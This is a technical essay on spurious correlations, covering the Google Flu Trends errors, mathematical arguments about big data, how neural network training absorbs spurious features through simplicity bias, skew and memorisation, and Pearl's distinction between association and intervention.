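A sounder cut-off comes from running random series that behave like the real data through the same search. For random walks, the study found that the best match exceeded 0.97 in only 5 per cent of cases, so even a correlation of 0.96 would not be significant. Choosing suitable random series is difficult, and both drift and extreme values affect how strong the matches are. For random values across the fifty US states, fewer than a third of the normally distributed sets had a match above 0.6, compared with 97 per cent of sets from a skewed distribution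 in which a few states had very high values.

One random walk matched a whole group of queries about pregnancy. Queries on the same subject tend to rise and fall together, so a series that matches one by accident usually matches many others. A researcher who did not know the series was random might have taken the group as confirmation that the match was real.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Correlate was a general version of the method behind Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published such figures, but one to two weeks late, while search data were available within about a day.

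To choose the searches for the system, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, started with weekly counts for 50 million of the most common queries, without removing any that seemed irrelevant. They tested 450 million models, one for each query in each of nine US regions. They fitted each model to 96 weeks of CDC data and tested its estimates on the other 32, doing this four times so that every week was used for testing once. They then ranked the queries by their average correlation with the CDC data.

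The final model added the best queries together and used their share of all searches, $Q$, to estimate the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, $I$:

$$\operatorname{logit}(I_t) = \alpha \operatorname{logit}(Q_t) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The model had one main coefficient, $\alpha$, fitted to 1,152 data points (128 weeks in each of nine regions). But the learning also included choosing the queries from 50 million candidates.

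The hundred highest-ranked queries included 19 with no connection to flu, such as searches about high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season. Ginsberg and colleagues describe an automatic cutoff. They added queries in order of rank and kept the top 45, which gave the best estimates for weeks left out of the fitting. All 19 unrelated queries ranked lower and were therefore excluded, though some later accounts say Google's engineers removed them by hand. Performance dropped sharply after the 81st query, "oscar nominations", was added.

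Basketball searches matched flu data because both rise in winter, not by pure chance. With 128 independent weeks, the best of 50 million random series would reach a correlation of only about 0.46. Ginsberg and colleagues had tried to reduce accidental matches by requiring a query to fit all nine regions, but all nine have winter, so seasonal matches could still pass. The 1,152 points also covered only four flu seasons, so they contained much less independent evidence about how epidemics differ than 1,152 separate observations would.

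In the first test, the model's estimates for 42 further weeks in each region had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. None of those weeks had been used to choose or fit the model. They came from 2007 and 2008, when flu again followed its usual seasonal pattern.

In spring 2009 a new H1N1 influenza virus began to spread, and Flu Trends missed the first wave. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared the model's estimates with official records. At the spring peak, 2.7 per cent of visits were for flu-like illness, while the model's estimates peaked at 1.5 per cent. The model captured only about 3 per cent of the illness above the normal seasonal level.

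Google replaced the model that September with one trained partly on the first wave. The new version later erred in the other direction, with estimates that were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. In the 2012–13 season it put the peak at 10.6 per cent of visits, when the official figure was 6.1. Olson and colleagues still found a strong correlation between its weekly estimates and the official ones that season, with an $r^2$ of 0.90. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a model's estimates can rise and fall at the right times and still greatly exaggerate an epidemic. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance.

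### Overfitting or a change in searches?

Overfitting means learning accidental features of the training data that do not recur. Flu Trends could easily have overfitted, because it drew its queries from 50 million candidates using only four winters of data. But the model did better on the 42 new weeks than on its training data, whereas queries that matched purely by chance would have failed on the new weeks. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, a review by Google and CDC staff, also took a successful test on a held-out season as a sign that the model was not overfitting.

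A test on another ordinary winter could not show whether the model was tracking flu or things that accompany flu in winter. Queries about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia made up 42 per cent of the original model's search volume. Cook and colleagues found that during the pandemic these searches fell below the level the old relationship predicted. In the first wave, the original model's estimates correlated with the official data at only 0.29.

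User behaviour may also have changed, since people may describe the same illness differently in summer or when a new virus is in the news. Cook and colleagues concede that the causes are hard to separate. Their updated model had a correlation of 0.95 in the first wave, but they had trained it on those weeks, so this result does not separate the causes.

Overfitting explains the overestimates after 2011 less well. Accidental matches should produce errors in both directions, but for two years nearly all the errors were overestimates. Heavy news coverage could have led healthy people to search for flu in 2012–13, but it hardly explains the whole period. Changes to Google's search engine are another possible cause. In June 2011, Google reported that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Either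 change could have led the same number of sick people to make more flu-related searches.

*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, an evaluation of the 2013–14 flu season, attributes the errors at least partly to such changes. Searches about flu treatments and about telling flu from a cold tracked the errors closely, but this evidence is circumstantial. Google never released the full list of queries, so outsiders could not check how each had changed.

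The same critics also blame Google's decision to leave earlier CDC reports out of the model. One week's error predicted the next week's, so Google could have corrected much of the error by comparing its estimates with the latest official figures. A simple forecast from delayed CDC data and the time of year had an average error of 0.311 percentage points, well below Flu Trends' 0.486. But the searches did carry useful information about flu, since the critics reduced the error to 0.232 by combining Flu Trends with the CDC data and correcting for recent errors.

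A model that already includes recent cases and the season has little use for a query that only tracks winter. The query must account for something the other inputs miss. Yang, Santillana and Kou, in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, built a flu model on this principle, combining search data with past values of the flu series. Hal Varian, an economist at Google, used the same approach for unemployment claims:

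$$y_t = a_0 + a_1 y_{t-1} + b x_t + e_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the number of new claims and $x_t$ is the volume of searches for "sign up for unemployment", both seasonally adjusted. Adding the searches reduced the one-step forecast error during the recession by about 8.7 per cent. This gain is modest compared with the very high correlations that first drew attention to search data, but it measures what the searches add to the information forecasters already had.

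### Must large databases contain spurious correlations?

In *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, Calude and Longo (2016) argue mathematically that any sufficiently large database must contain regularities, whatever the data are about. They were replying to Chris Anderson of *Wired*, who argued in 2008 that "with enough data, the numbers speak for themselves", so science could do without theories.

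The string 01100110 contains no three equal digits at equal spacing. Adding a ninth digit always creates such a pattern, because a 0 completes one at positions 1, 5 and 9, and a 1 completes one at positions 3, 6 and 9. All 512 strings of nine binary digits contain a pattern like this. Van der Waerden's theorem extends the result to patterns of any length and any number of different digits, provided the string is long enough.

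They also use Ramsey's theorem, which implies that any group of six people includes three who have all met one another or three who are all strangers. The theorem also applies to the variables in a database if each pair is classed as "correlated" or "uncorrelated". For any chosen group size, a large enough database must contain a group of that size in which all the pairs fall into the same class. But that class may be "uncorrelated", so the theorem does not guarantee any correlations in the ordinary sense.

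A different argument does prove that a large enough collection of series must contain a high Pearson's $r$. Every series of nineteen values is a point on the sphere described earlier. If no two series in a collection have a correlation above 0.93, then caps drawn around their points, each with a radius of half the angle that corresponds to 0.93, do not overlap. Each cap covers about 4 parts in 100 trillion of the surface, so at most about 25 trillion caps fit. Any larger collection must contain a correlation above 0.93. This guarantee matters little in practice, because about 25,000 series are enough to produce such a correlation by chance.

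Calude and Longo also claim that most correlations are spurious. They define a correlation as spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and they treat data as random if no program can compress them. The share of all $n$-digit strings that a program can shorten by a fraction $a$ is less than $2^{-an}$, so almost all long strings are random in this sense.

This counts every possible database equally, including the vast majority that no one will ever collect, so little follows from it about the data people actually have. Calude and Longo cite a benchmark in which compression shortened files by 13.6 per cent on average, and they calculate that a random string of 2,048 digits would shrink that much with a probability below $10^{-82}$. Ordinary files are therefore very different from typical random strings.

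The theorems also concern patterns within a single dataset, while a test on held-out data checks whether a pattern recurs in new data. Suppose someone searches 318 million pairs of random series and finds a correlation of 0.93. Over another nineteen years of random values, the same pair's correlation has an expected value of zero and only a 2.5 per cent chance of exceeding 0.46.

The size of the original search makes no difference to this second test. Let $L$ be a model's true average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\hat{L}$ its average loss on $n$ independent held-out examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives

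$$P\big(|\hat{L} - L| > \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

About 740 held-out examples are enough to estimate a model's loss to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, however many candidates the developer chose the model from, provided the choice did not use those examples. If the developer also compares candidates on the held-out data, the bound on the probability of a larger error grows in proportion to the number of candidates. For 50 million candidates, the same guarantee requires about 4,300 examples, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A bigger search therefore does not by itself make learning impossible.

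Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the held-out examples come from the same conditions in which the model will be used. Calude and Longo's remaining argument is about whether past conditions return. They cite Kac's lemma, by which a system's average time to return to a given set of states is one divided by the probability of that set. If 100 numbered balls move at random between two urns, one ball a second, the average time until all are back in the first urn is $2^{100}$ seconds, about 3 trillion times the age of the universe. However, the whole system rarely has to return for a prediction to be useful. For Flu Trends, only the relation between flu and searches had to stay roughly the same, and it did for two more winters before the 2009 pandemic.

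## How does training turn a spurious correlation into part of the model?

Standard training gives a spurious feature a weight whenever that lowers the average error. Neural networks sometimes rely on a spurious feature even when a stable feature predicts the target perfectly. A stable feature is one whose relation to the target stays the same when conditions change.

### A regression worked by hand

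Suppose an analyst wants to predict $Y$, the number of logisticians in the District of Columbia, from two features. $X$ is a real cause, such as the amount of freight that local firms handle, and $S$ is the volume of searches for "I can't even". All three are deviations from their averages, in units that give $X$ a variance of 1. In the training years,

$$Y = X + N, \qquad S = Y + M$$

where $N$ and $M$ are independent noise with variances of 1 and 0.25. The equation for $S$ only describes how the numbers happen to line up in those years. Its correlation with $Y$ is 0.94, close to the 0.92 in Vigen's data, while the correlation of $X$ with $Y$ is 0.71.

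The variance of $Y$ is 1 + 1 = 2, and the variance of $S$ is 2 + 0.25 = 2.25. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations. It is 1 for $X$ and $Y$, 1 for $X$ and $S$, and 2 for $S$ and $Y$. A model that predicts $aX + bS$ therefore has an average squared error of

$$L(a,b) = 2 - 2a - 4b + a^2 + 2ab + 2.25\,b^2$$

Least squares chooses the lowest point, where the slope of $L$ is zero in both directions:

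$$a + b = 1, \qquad a + 2.25\,b = 2$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $1.25\,b = 1$, so $b = 0.8$ and $a = 0.2$. The searches get four times the weight of the real cause. The remaining error is

$$Y - 0.2X - 0.8S = 0.2N - 0.8M$$

and its average square is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. With $X$ alone, the best weight is 1 and the average squared error is 1.0.

Every number in $L$ is a variance or a covariance, so it makes no difference whether a link is causal. Suppose that searches for "I can't even" did create jobs, with $Y = 0.2X + 0.8S$ plus noise of variance 0.2, and that $X$ and $S$ had the same variances and covariance as before. The numbers in $L$ would be the same, and so would the weights.

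Computers often find such weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. If the weights start at zero and the step size is 0.1, the first step gives $X$ a weight of 0.2 and $S$ a weight of 0.4, because $S$ has twice the covariance with $Y$. The weight on $X$, the real cause, reaches about 0.31 after four steps, then falls back towards 0.2 as the weight on $S$ keeps growing.

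Now suppose the phrase goes out of fashion, and searches for it vary independently of freight and logisticians, with the same variance as before. The error becomes $0.8X + N - 0.8S$, and its average square is

$$0.64 + 1 + 0.64 \times 2.25 = 3.08$$

| Model | Error in the training years | Error after the link breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| $X$ alone | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $X$ and $S$ | 0.2 | 3.08 |

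The model with both features is now worse than a constant guess. It would still be the better choice over a long period if the link rarely failed. If the link failed in a share $q$ of future years, the model's average error would be $0.2(1-q) + 3.08q$, which exceeds 1.0 once $q$ is above 28 per cent.

The searches help in this example because they contain information that freight lacks, namely the value of $N$. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies spurious features that have no such information, such as a blue background that may go with the label "boat" only because boats are usually on water. It proves that ordinary least squares then learns no spurious correlation on average. In the logisticians example, replacing $S = Y + M$ with $S = X + M$ changes the equations to $a + b = 1$ and $a + 1.25\,b = 1$, which give $b = 0$.

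Ridge regression, a common variant, removes that protection by adding a penalty $\lambda(a^2 + b^2)$ to keep the weights small. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the weights become 0.72 on $X$ and 0.21 on $S$. Two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight, so the penalty spreads the weight over correlated features. Developers usually choose the penalty that gives the lowest error on test data from the same source. Bombari and Mondelli prove that this choice lies in a range where the model uses the spurious feature, and uses it more as the penalty grows.

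### Simplicity bias

If freight determined the number of logisticians exactly, least squares would give the searches no weight, since $X$ alone would leave no error. Neural networks sometimes give weight to a spurious feature even in such cases. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the sum, for instance by turning negative values into zero (a ReLU unit). Usually many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and the training method determines which one results. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each step from a small batch of examples.

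Simplicity bias is the tendency of this kind of training to produce simple models. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measured it with artificial data, which allowed an exact definition of simplicity. A feature is simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to get the best accuracy the feature allows. The simplest feature in the paper needs one piece, because all the positive examples lie above 0.1 and all the negative ones below −0.1. A "5-slab" feature needs four, because the two classes alternate in five bands. Either feature alone predicts the class perfectly.

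Shah and colleagues trained networks on one dataset with a single simple feature and 49 slab features. To see which features a network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples and measured how well the network still ranked positives above negatives, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the score to 0.5, while shuffling all 49 slab features at once left it at 1.0. The result was the same for three types of network, and for a wide network with 249 complex features. When the simple feature was missing from the training data, the networks learned the slab features and reached 100 per cent accuracy.

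The same pattern appeared in images that placed a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Training can lead a network to rely on a simple feature even when more complex features are more accurate. In another dataset, noise limited the simple feature to 95 per cent accuracy, while each slab feature still predicted the label perfectly. Six fully connected networks of different sizes reached only 94 to 95 per cent accuracy on test data, and shuffling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance. An extensive search over learning rates and other settings did not help.

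Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this for a network with one layer of ReLU units, trained on one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and many noise features. After a few steps, the weights on the linear feature are larger than those on the 3-slab feature by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs. This is probably because a 3-slab feature puts one class in the middle and the other on both sides. Both classes have the same average, so the gradient along that feature is almost zero in the first steps. By the time the network could learn the 3-slab feature, it has already removed most of the loss by using the linear one.

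These results come from constructed data, and "simple" is hard to define for ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic images because there was no general definition of a feature. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) similarly criticizes earlier measures for needing carefully controlled datasets.

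It is also unclear whether simplicity is the cause. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of training, reviews evidence that networks first learn differences between class averages, then covariances, and later more complicated statistics. Language models likewise learn early which word tends to follow which. This fits a simplicity bias, but *Position* suggests that the bias may be towards patterns that occur unusually often, which in natural data also tend to be simple. The slab experiments do not rule this out, because each band contains only some of the examples in its class, so each piece of the complex pattern is also rarer.

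### Few exceptions

Simplicity bias cannot be the whole explanation, because networks also use spurious features when the stable feature is just as simple. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks that they made as easy as possible. The stable feature predicts the label perfectly, a straight boundary can separate the classes, and the spurious feature has only two values and sometimes disagrees with the label. They found two causes, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew. Both arise because exceptions to the spurious correlation are rare.

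Geometric skew concerns the margin, the gap between the boundary and the nearest training examples. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on the usual classification losses slowly approaches the boundary with the widest margin. Finding that boundary is the same as finding the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

Take the cows and camels again. Let a shape feature be positive for cows and negative for camels, and let a ground feature be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. A positive score means "cow". Suppose the most ambiguous cow on grass has a shape value of 0.5, while the few cows on sand all have values of at least 2, since a small group is less likely to include an odd-looking animal. The camels mirror this. A model that uses shape alone needs a weight of 2 to give the ambiguous cow a score of 1. With weights $a$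 on shape and $b$ on ground, the conditions are

$$0.5a + b \ge 1, \qquad 2a - b \ge 1$$

and the smallest weights that meet both are $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.6$. Their overall size, or norm, is $\sqrt{0.64 + 0.36} = 1$, half that of the shape-only model, so the margin is twice as wide. If an odd-looking cow with a shape value of 0.5 later turns up on sand, its score is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and the model labels it a camel. The shape-only model would have been right.

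Nagarajan and colleagues found that real data have this geometry. For features computed from images of handwritten digits, the norm needed to separate the classes grew with the number of examples, so a small group of exceptions needs a smaller norm than the whole dataset. Let $R$ be the norm needed for the exceptions alone divided by the norm needed for everything, using only stable features. They prove that the weight on a spurious feature with values ±1 satisfies

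$$1 - 2\sqrt{R} \;\le\; w_{\text{spurious}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{R} - 1$$

As exceptions become rarer, $R$ approaches 0 and the weight must rise to about 1 or more. Reversing the spurious feature then lowers an example's score by about 2, so an example that scored 1 is misclassified. If fitting the exceptions takes as large a norm as fitting the whole dataset, $R$ is 1 and the weight must be zero.

The same reasoning may explain some failures that do not look like spurious correlations. In one experiment, most photographs of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a few had a greenish one, with no link between tint and animal. The accuracy of a ResNet, a widely used image network, fell by at least about 20 per cent when every test image was greenish. Nagarajan and colleagues trace this to a correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels, which a person looking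 at the pictures would not notice.

Statistical skew comes from the order in which gradient descent learns. Suppose every cow has a shape value of 1 and every camel −1. The conditions become $a + b \ge 1$ and $a - b \ge 1$, and the smallest weights are $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the widest-margin boundary ignores the ground. But training has to reach that boundary, and at the start all examples have about the same loss. If a share $p$ of the animals stand on their usual ground, the first step moves $a$ by an amount proportional to 1 and $b$ by an amount proportional to

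$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

which is 0.8 when $p$ is 0.9.

Later steps undo this very slowly. With the exponential loss $e^{-ys}$, where $s$ is the score and $y$ the label (+1 or −1), the pull of the majority on $b$ balances that of the exceptions when

$$p\,e^{-b} = (1-p)\,e^{b}, \qquad \text{so} \quad b = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For $p = 0.9$, $b$ settles at about 1.1, while $a$ grows roughly as $\ln(0.6\,t)$, where $t$ is the number of steps times the step size. The ratio of $b$ to $a$ is about 0.17 at $t$ = 1,000 and 0.08 at $t$ = 1,000,000, so training a thousand times longer only halves it. Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general result of the same form. At $t$ = 1,000, the model still classifies every ordinary cow correctly, but it would fail if the ground signal became about six times stronger than in training.

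To isolate this effect in neural networks, researchers made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They then made a second version of the dataset in which the agreeing images were repeated until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The repeated images occupy the same points as the originals, so the widest-margin boundary is the same for both versions. But networks trained on the unbalanced version relied more on the spurious feature, for both digits and small photographs.

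Signal strength and the rarity of exceptions can combine. In a toy model in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the stable input has size $\beta_c$, and the spurious input has size $\beta_s$ and agrees with the label in a share $\alpha$ of examples. The spurious feature has the stronger pull when

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

These two quantities are also the sizes of the first gradient steps. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a spurious feature has to be only 1.25 times as strong as the stable one to meet the condition. In simulations with a linear model, the highest loss on the exceptions changed at about the boundary the condition predicts.

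### Memorised exceptions

An overparameterised model has more than enough parameters to fit every training example, including mislabelled or unusual ones. It can therefore use a spurious feature for most examples and memorise the exceptions from their accidental details. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether larger models are more prone to this.

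Researchers trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which most blond people are women. To counter the imbalance, they gave rare groups more weight in the loss. The narrowest network had an error rate of 25.6 per cent on the group where it did worst. In networks wide enough to fit every training image, the worst-group error exceeded 60 per cent, even though their average error was lower. The error was highest for blond men, the smallest group. Network size is only part of the problem, because without the extra weight, networks of every size did badly on rare groups.

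Sagawa and colleagues explain this by the number of examples a model has to memorise. Suppose 300 of 3,000 training examples are exceptions to a spurious correlation, and the stable feature is noisy and gives the wrong answer for 16 per cent of all examples. A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorise the 300 exceptions, while one that uses the stable feature has to memorise about 480. Each memorised example adds to the norm of the weights, and training favours a small norm, so it favours the spurious feature. A small model cannot memorise either set, so it does better with the stable feature if the exceptions are weighted heavily in the loss.

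Their simulations support this. When 90 per cent of examples were in the majority and the stable feature was much noisier than the spurious one, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5 per cent, compared with about 55 per cent for very large models. When the groups were equal in size, larger models did better than smaller ones on the worst group too. Discarding most of the majority images leaves a model that uses the stable feature with fewer examples to memorise. In a test of this on the CelebA photographs, a large network trained on only 3.4 per cent of the images, with equal groups, had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent.

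The formal proof covers only extreme cases, in which at most one example in 2,001 is an exception. It also assumes that the stable feature is noisy, so it does not explain why a network would ignore a perfect one. Bombari and Mondelli reach a related conclusion by showing that a model with many random features behaves like ridge regression on the original inputs, with a penalty that depends on how overparameterised the model is. As in the logisticians example, such a penalty can make the model give weight to a spurious feature that adds no information.

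### Availability and predictivity

A model can also give weight to a feature because it is easy to extract from the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract it. The researchers made each artificial input by adding two signals together, and they varied how much they amplified each one. One of the signals, the stable feature, indicated the right label 90 per cent of the time.

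Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would use the weaker one to some extent. Hermann and colleagues compared each network with the best possible classifier for the same data and counted only the excess as shortcut bias. When both features predicted the label correctly 90 per cent of the time, the networks relied more on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on it even when it was less accurate. With an amplification ratio of 64 and a shortcut that was correct 85 per cent of the time, the bias grew as the network got deeper. Linear networks had little bias.

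Their theory gives a rule for very wide ReLU networks with two layers. Let $\mu$ be the distance of each class average from zero, in standard deviations, and $a$ the amplification. The network is biased towards the more available feature, here the shortcut $s$, when

$$a_s\,\mu_s > a_c\,\mu_c$$

where $c$ is the stable feature. An accuracy of 90 per cent corresponds to a $\mu$ of 1.28 and one of 85 per cent to 1.04, so the shortcut needs an amplification only 1.24 times as large. A shortcut that is right 60 per cent of the time needs about 5.1 times. The rule gives the direction of the bias but is a poor guide to its practical size. It depends on several approximations, and in the derivation the two features first differ at the ninth derivative of the measure of sensitivity.

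Linear networks are unbiased, but Nagarajan and colleagues found that linear classifiers absorb spurious correlations. These results differ largely because of when training stops and whether a penalty applies. In least squares without a penalty, doubling a feature's scale halves its final weight and leaves the predictions unchanged. Early in gradient descent, the same doubling makes the feature's contribution to the prediction grow four times as fast. A linear model can therefore rely more on an amplified feature early in training than it does later.

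Enlarging a feature in an image, like amplifying it, makes a network rely on it more. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. It relied on the larger shape's colour even when the smaller shape's colour predicted the label more reliably. When they made the background in pictures of birds a better predictor of the type of bird, the network's mistakes on birds in unusual surroundings increased much faster than an ideal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird or removing the colour from the background improved the network's accuracy.

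Availability is harder to separate from predictivity outside such experiments. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a measure of availability in a network, but it rises with the shortcut's correlation with the true label. The measure can also miss a shortcut that the network learns later than others in the same dataset.

The training method also affects how much a model relies on a spurious feature. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, a newer method that turns gradients into weight changes differently, on images of digits with one spurious pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD did better on images where the pixel pointed to the wrong digit, because the digit was the stronger signal and SGD concentrated on it. As the pixel became brighter, Muon overtook SGD because it learns both features at the same time. SGD's simplicity bias, which earlier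 work had claimed makes it more vulnerable to spurious features, can therefore protect a model if the stable feature is dominant.

### More data, larger models and pretraining

More training data can also change which feature a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the data. A model $p$ has a fixed cost $L(p)$, the number of bits needed to describe it, plus a cost for each of the $N$ examples that depends on how poorly it predicts them:

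$$\text{total cost} = L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

Here $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits needed per label compared with knowing the probabilities perfectly. Suppose a shortcut needs 100 bits to describe and 0.3 extra bits per example, while a model based on stable features needs 1,000 bits to describe and 0.05 extra bits per example. The shortcut needs fewer bits in total with fewer than 3,600 examples, and the stable model needs fewer with more.

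With even more data, the advantage can shift from the stable model to a more complex one that identifies the hospital or camera each image came from and uses correlations specific to that source. If this model takes 10,000 bits to describe and predicts perfectly, it gives the shortest total description after 180,000 examples. It may then fail at a new hospital. Marty and colleagues tested this idea with digits that had a misleading colour and a watermark from a set of patterns specific to each source. They report that the networks switched solutions in the order the theory predicts. The first switch, from the shortcut to stable features, requires the stable model to predict the training data better. If the shortcut is equally accurate and simpler, no amount of data from the same sources will give the stable model a shorter total description.

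Researchers agree less about the effect of model size. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) notes that larger networks seem to have an additional simplicity bias, which helps prevent overfitting. Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models had lower average errors but higher errors on rare groups. Both can be true, since a model that learns a simple rule for the majority and memorises the exceptions does well on average.

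Pretraining a model on a large general dataset before adapting it to a particular task could help by making stable features more available, but it does not remove the problem. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their model-size experiment using features from a pretrained network on Waterbirds, a benchmark that pairs types of bird with land or water backgrounds. The best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6 per cent, while every model large enough to fit all the training data had a worst-group error of at least 42.4 per cent. Hermann and colleagues also found that changing the background affected networks pretrained on ImageNet.

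### Which explanations compete?

Simplicity bias and the two skews are separate causes. In the slab dataset where every feature predicts the label perfectly, no examples break the correlation, so neither skew can explain why networks ignore the complex features. In the tasks of Nagarajan and colleagues, a straight boundary is enough to separate the classes using the stable feature, so simplicity gives the spurious feature no advantage. Availability, however, overlaps with simplicity, because Hermann and colleagues count a feature as less available when a model must undo several nonlinear steps to recover it.

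Geometric skew and memorisation are compatible explanations, because in both a model with a small norm relies on the spurious feature for the majority of examples and uses the rest of its weights to fit a few exceptions. Statistical skew can add to either effect when training stops early, as it always does in practice.

The explanations conflict over whether more data of the same kind would help. Marty and colleagues predict that it will, up to a point, whenever stable features are complex but more accurate. In the memorisation explanation, the spurious feature's advantage depends mainly on proportions. Doubling the dataset doubles both the exceptions and the examples that the stable feature gets wrong, so the advantage remains. Geometric skew implies the same result if the required norm grows as a fixed power of the number of examples, since $R$ then depends only on the share of exceptions.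 The correct prediction probably depends on whether the model has yet to learn the stable feature or has already learned it but the feature is noisy.

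## Why can the model not tell a causal link from a spurious one?

A model cannot tell a causal link from a spurious one because both can produce the same training data. Any prediction rule then has the same average error whichever explanation is true, so training does not favor either one.

### Two explanations for the same data

Let $S$ be 1 in a year when searches for "I can't even" are high and 0 when they are low. Let $Y$ be 1 in a year when the District of Columbia has many logisticians and 0 otherwise. Suppose the years are independent, so that we can ignore drift.

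In model A, searches ($S$) cause hiring ($Y$). $S$ is 1 in half of all years, and $Y$ equals $S$ with 90 per cent probability. In model B, a hidden variable $H$, such as an economic boom, causes both. A boom occurs in half of all years, $S$ always equals $H$, and $Y$ equals $H$ with 90 per cent probability.

| Probability | Model A: $S$ causes $Y$ | Model B: $H$ causes both |
|---|---|---|
| $S=1$ and $Y=1$ | 0.45 | 0.45 |
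| $S=1$ and $Y=0$ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| $S=0$ and $Y=1$ | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| $S=0$ and $Y=0$ | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| $Y=1$ when $S$ happens to be 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| $Y=1$ when someone sets $S$ to 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The models differ only in the last row. If the city paid people to search for the phrase every year, under model A there would be many logisticians in 90 per cent of years. Under model B the payments would not affect the boom, so the figure would stay at 50 per cent.

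The average loss of a predictor $f$ is

$$\sum_{s,y} P(s,y)\,\ell\big(f(s),\,y\big)$$

which depends on the first four rows of the table and nothing else. Every predictor therefore has the same loss under A as under B, and gradient descent takes the same steps on average. More data would only measure the same four numbers more precisely.

Those numbers do limit the possible effect a little. $S$ is already 1 in half of all years, so setting it to 1 would change nothing in those years, which contribute 0.45 to the probability that $Y=1$. The other half could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5, so the probability after the intervention lies between 0.45 and 0.95. By the same reasoning, setting $S$ to 0 gives a probability between 0.05 and 0.55. Raising searches could make a year with many logisticians up to 90 percentage points more likely or up to 10 points less likely, so the data do not show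 whether the effect is positive.

### Pearl's three levels

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Association concerns what one observation implies about another. For example, a shop can work out from its receipts that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention concerns what would happen if someone changed something, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened if the past had been different.

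| Level | Notation | Question about the logisticians | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | $P(y \mid s)$ | Searches are high. How likely are many logisticians? | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Intervention | $P(y \mid do(s))$ | Someone makes searches high. How likely are many logisticians? | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual | $P(y_s \mid s', y')$ | Both were low. How likely would many logisticians have been if searches had been high? | 0.89 to 1 | 0 |

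*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict labels from examples, at the level of association, and learning by trying out actions at the level of intervention.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the gap between association and intervention with a dice game. A player rolls two dice and reports only their sum and their difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so the difference must be 0. But if the player reports a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the probability that the difference is 0 is only 1/6.

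An association in the data can even have the opposite sign from the causal effect. In another example, the survival rate is 43 percentage points higher among patients who take a drug than among those who do not. Yet 25 per cent of all patients would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40 per cent if no one did. The drug looks beneficial in the records because doctors gave it to the patients who could benefit from it.

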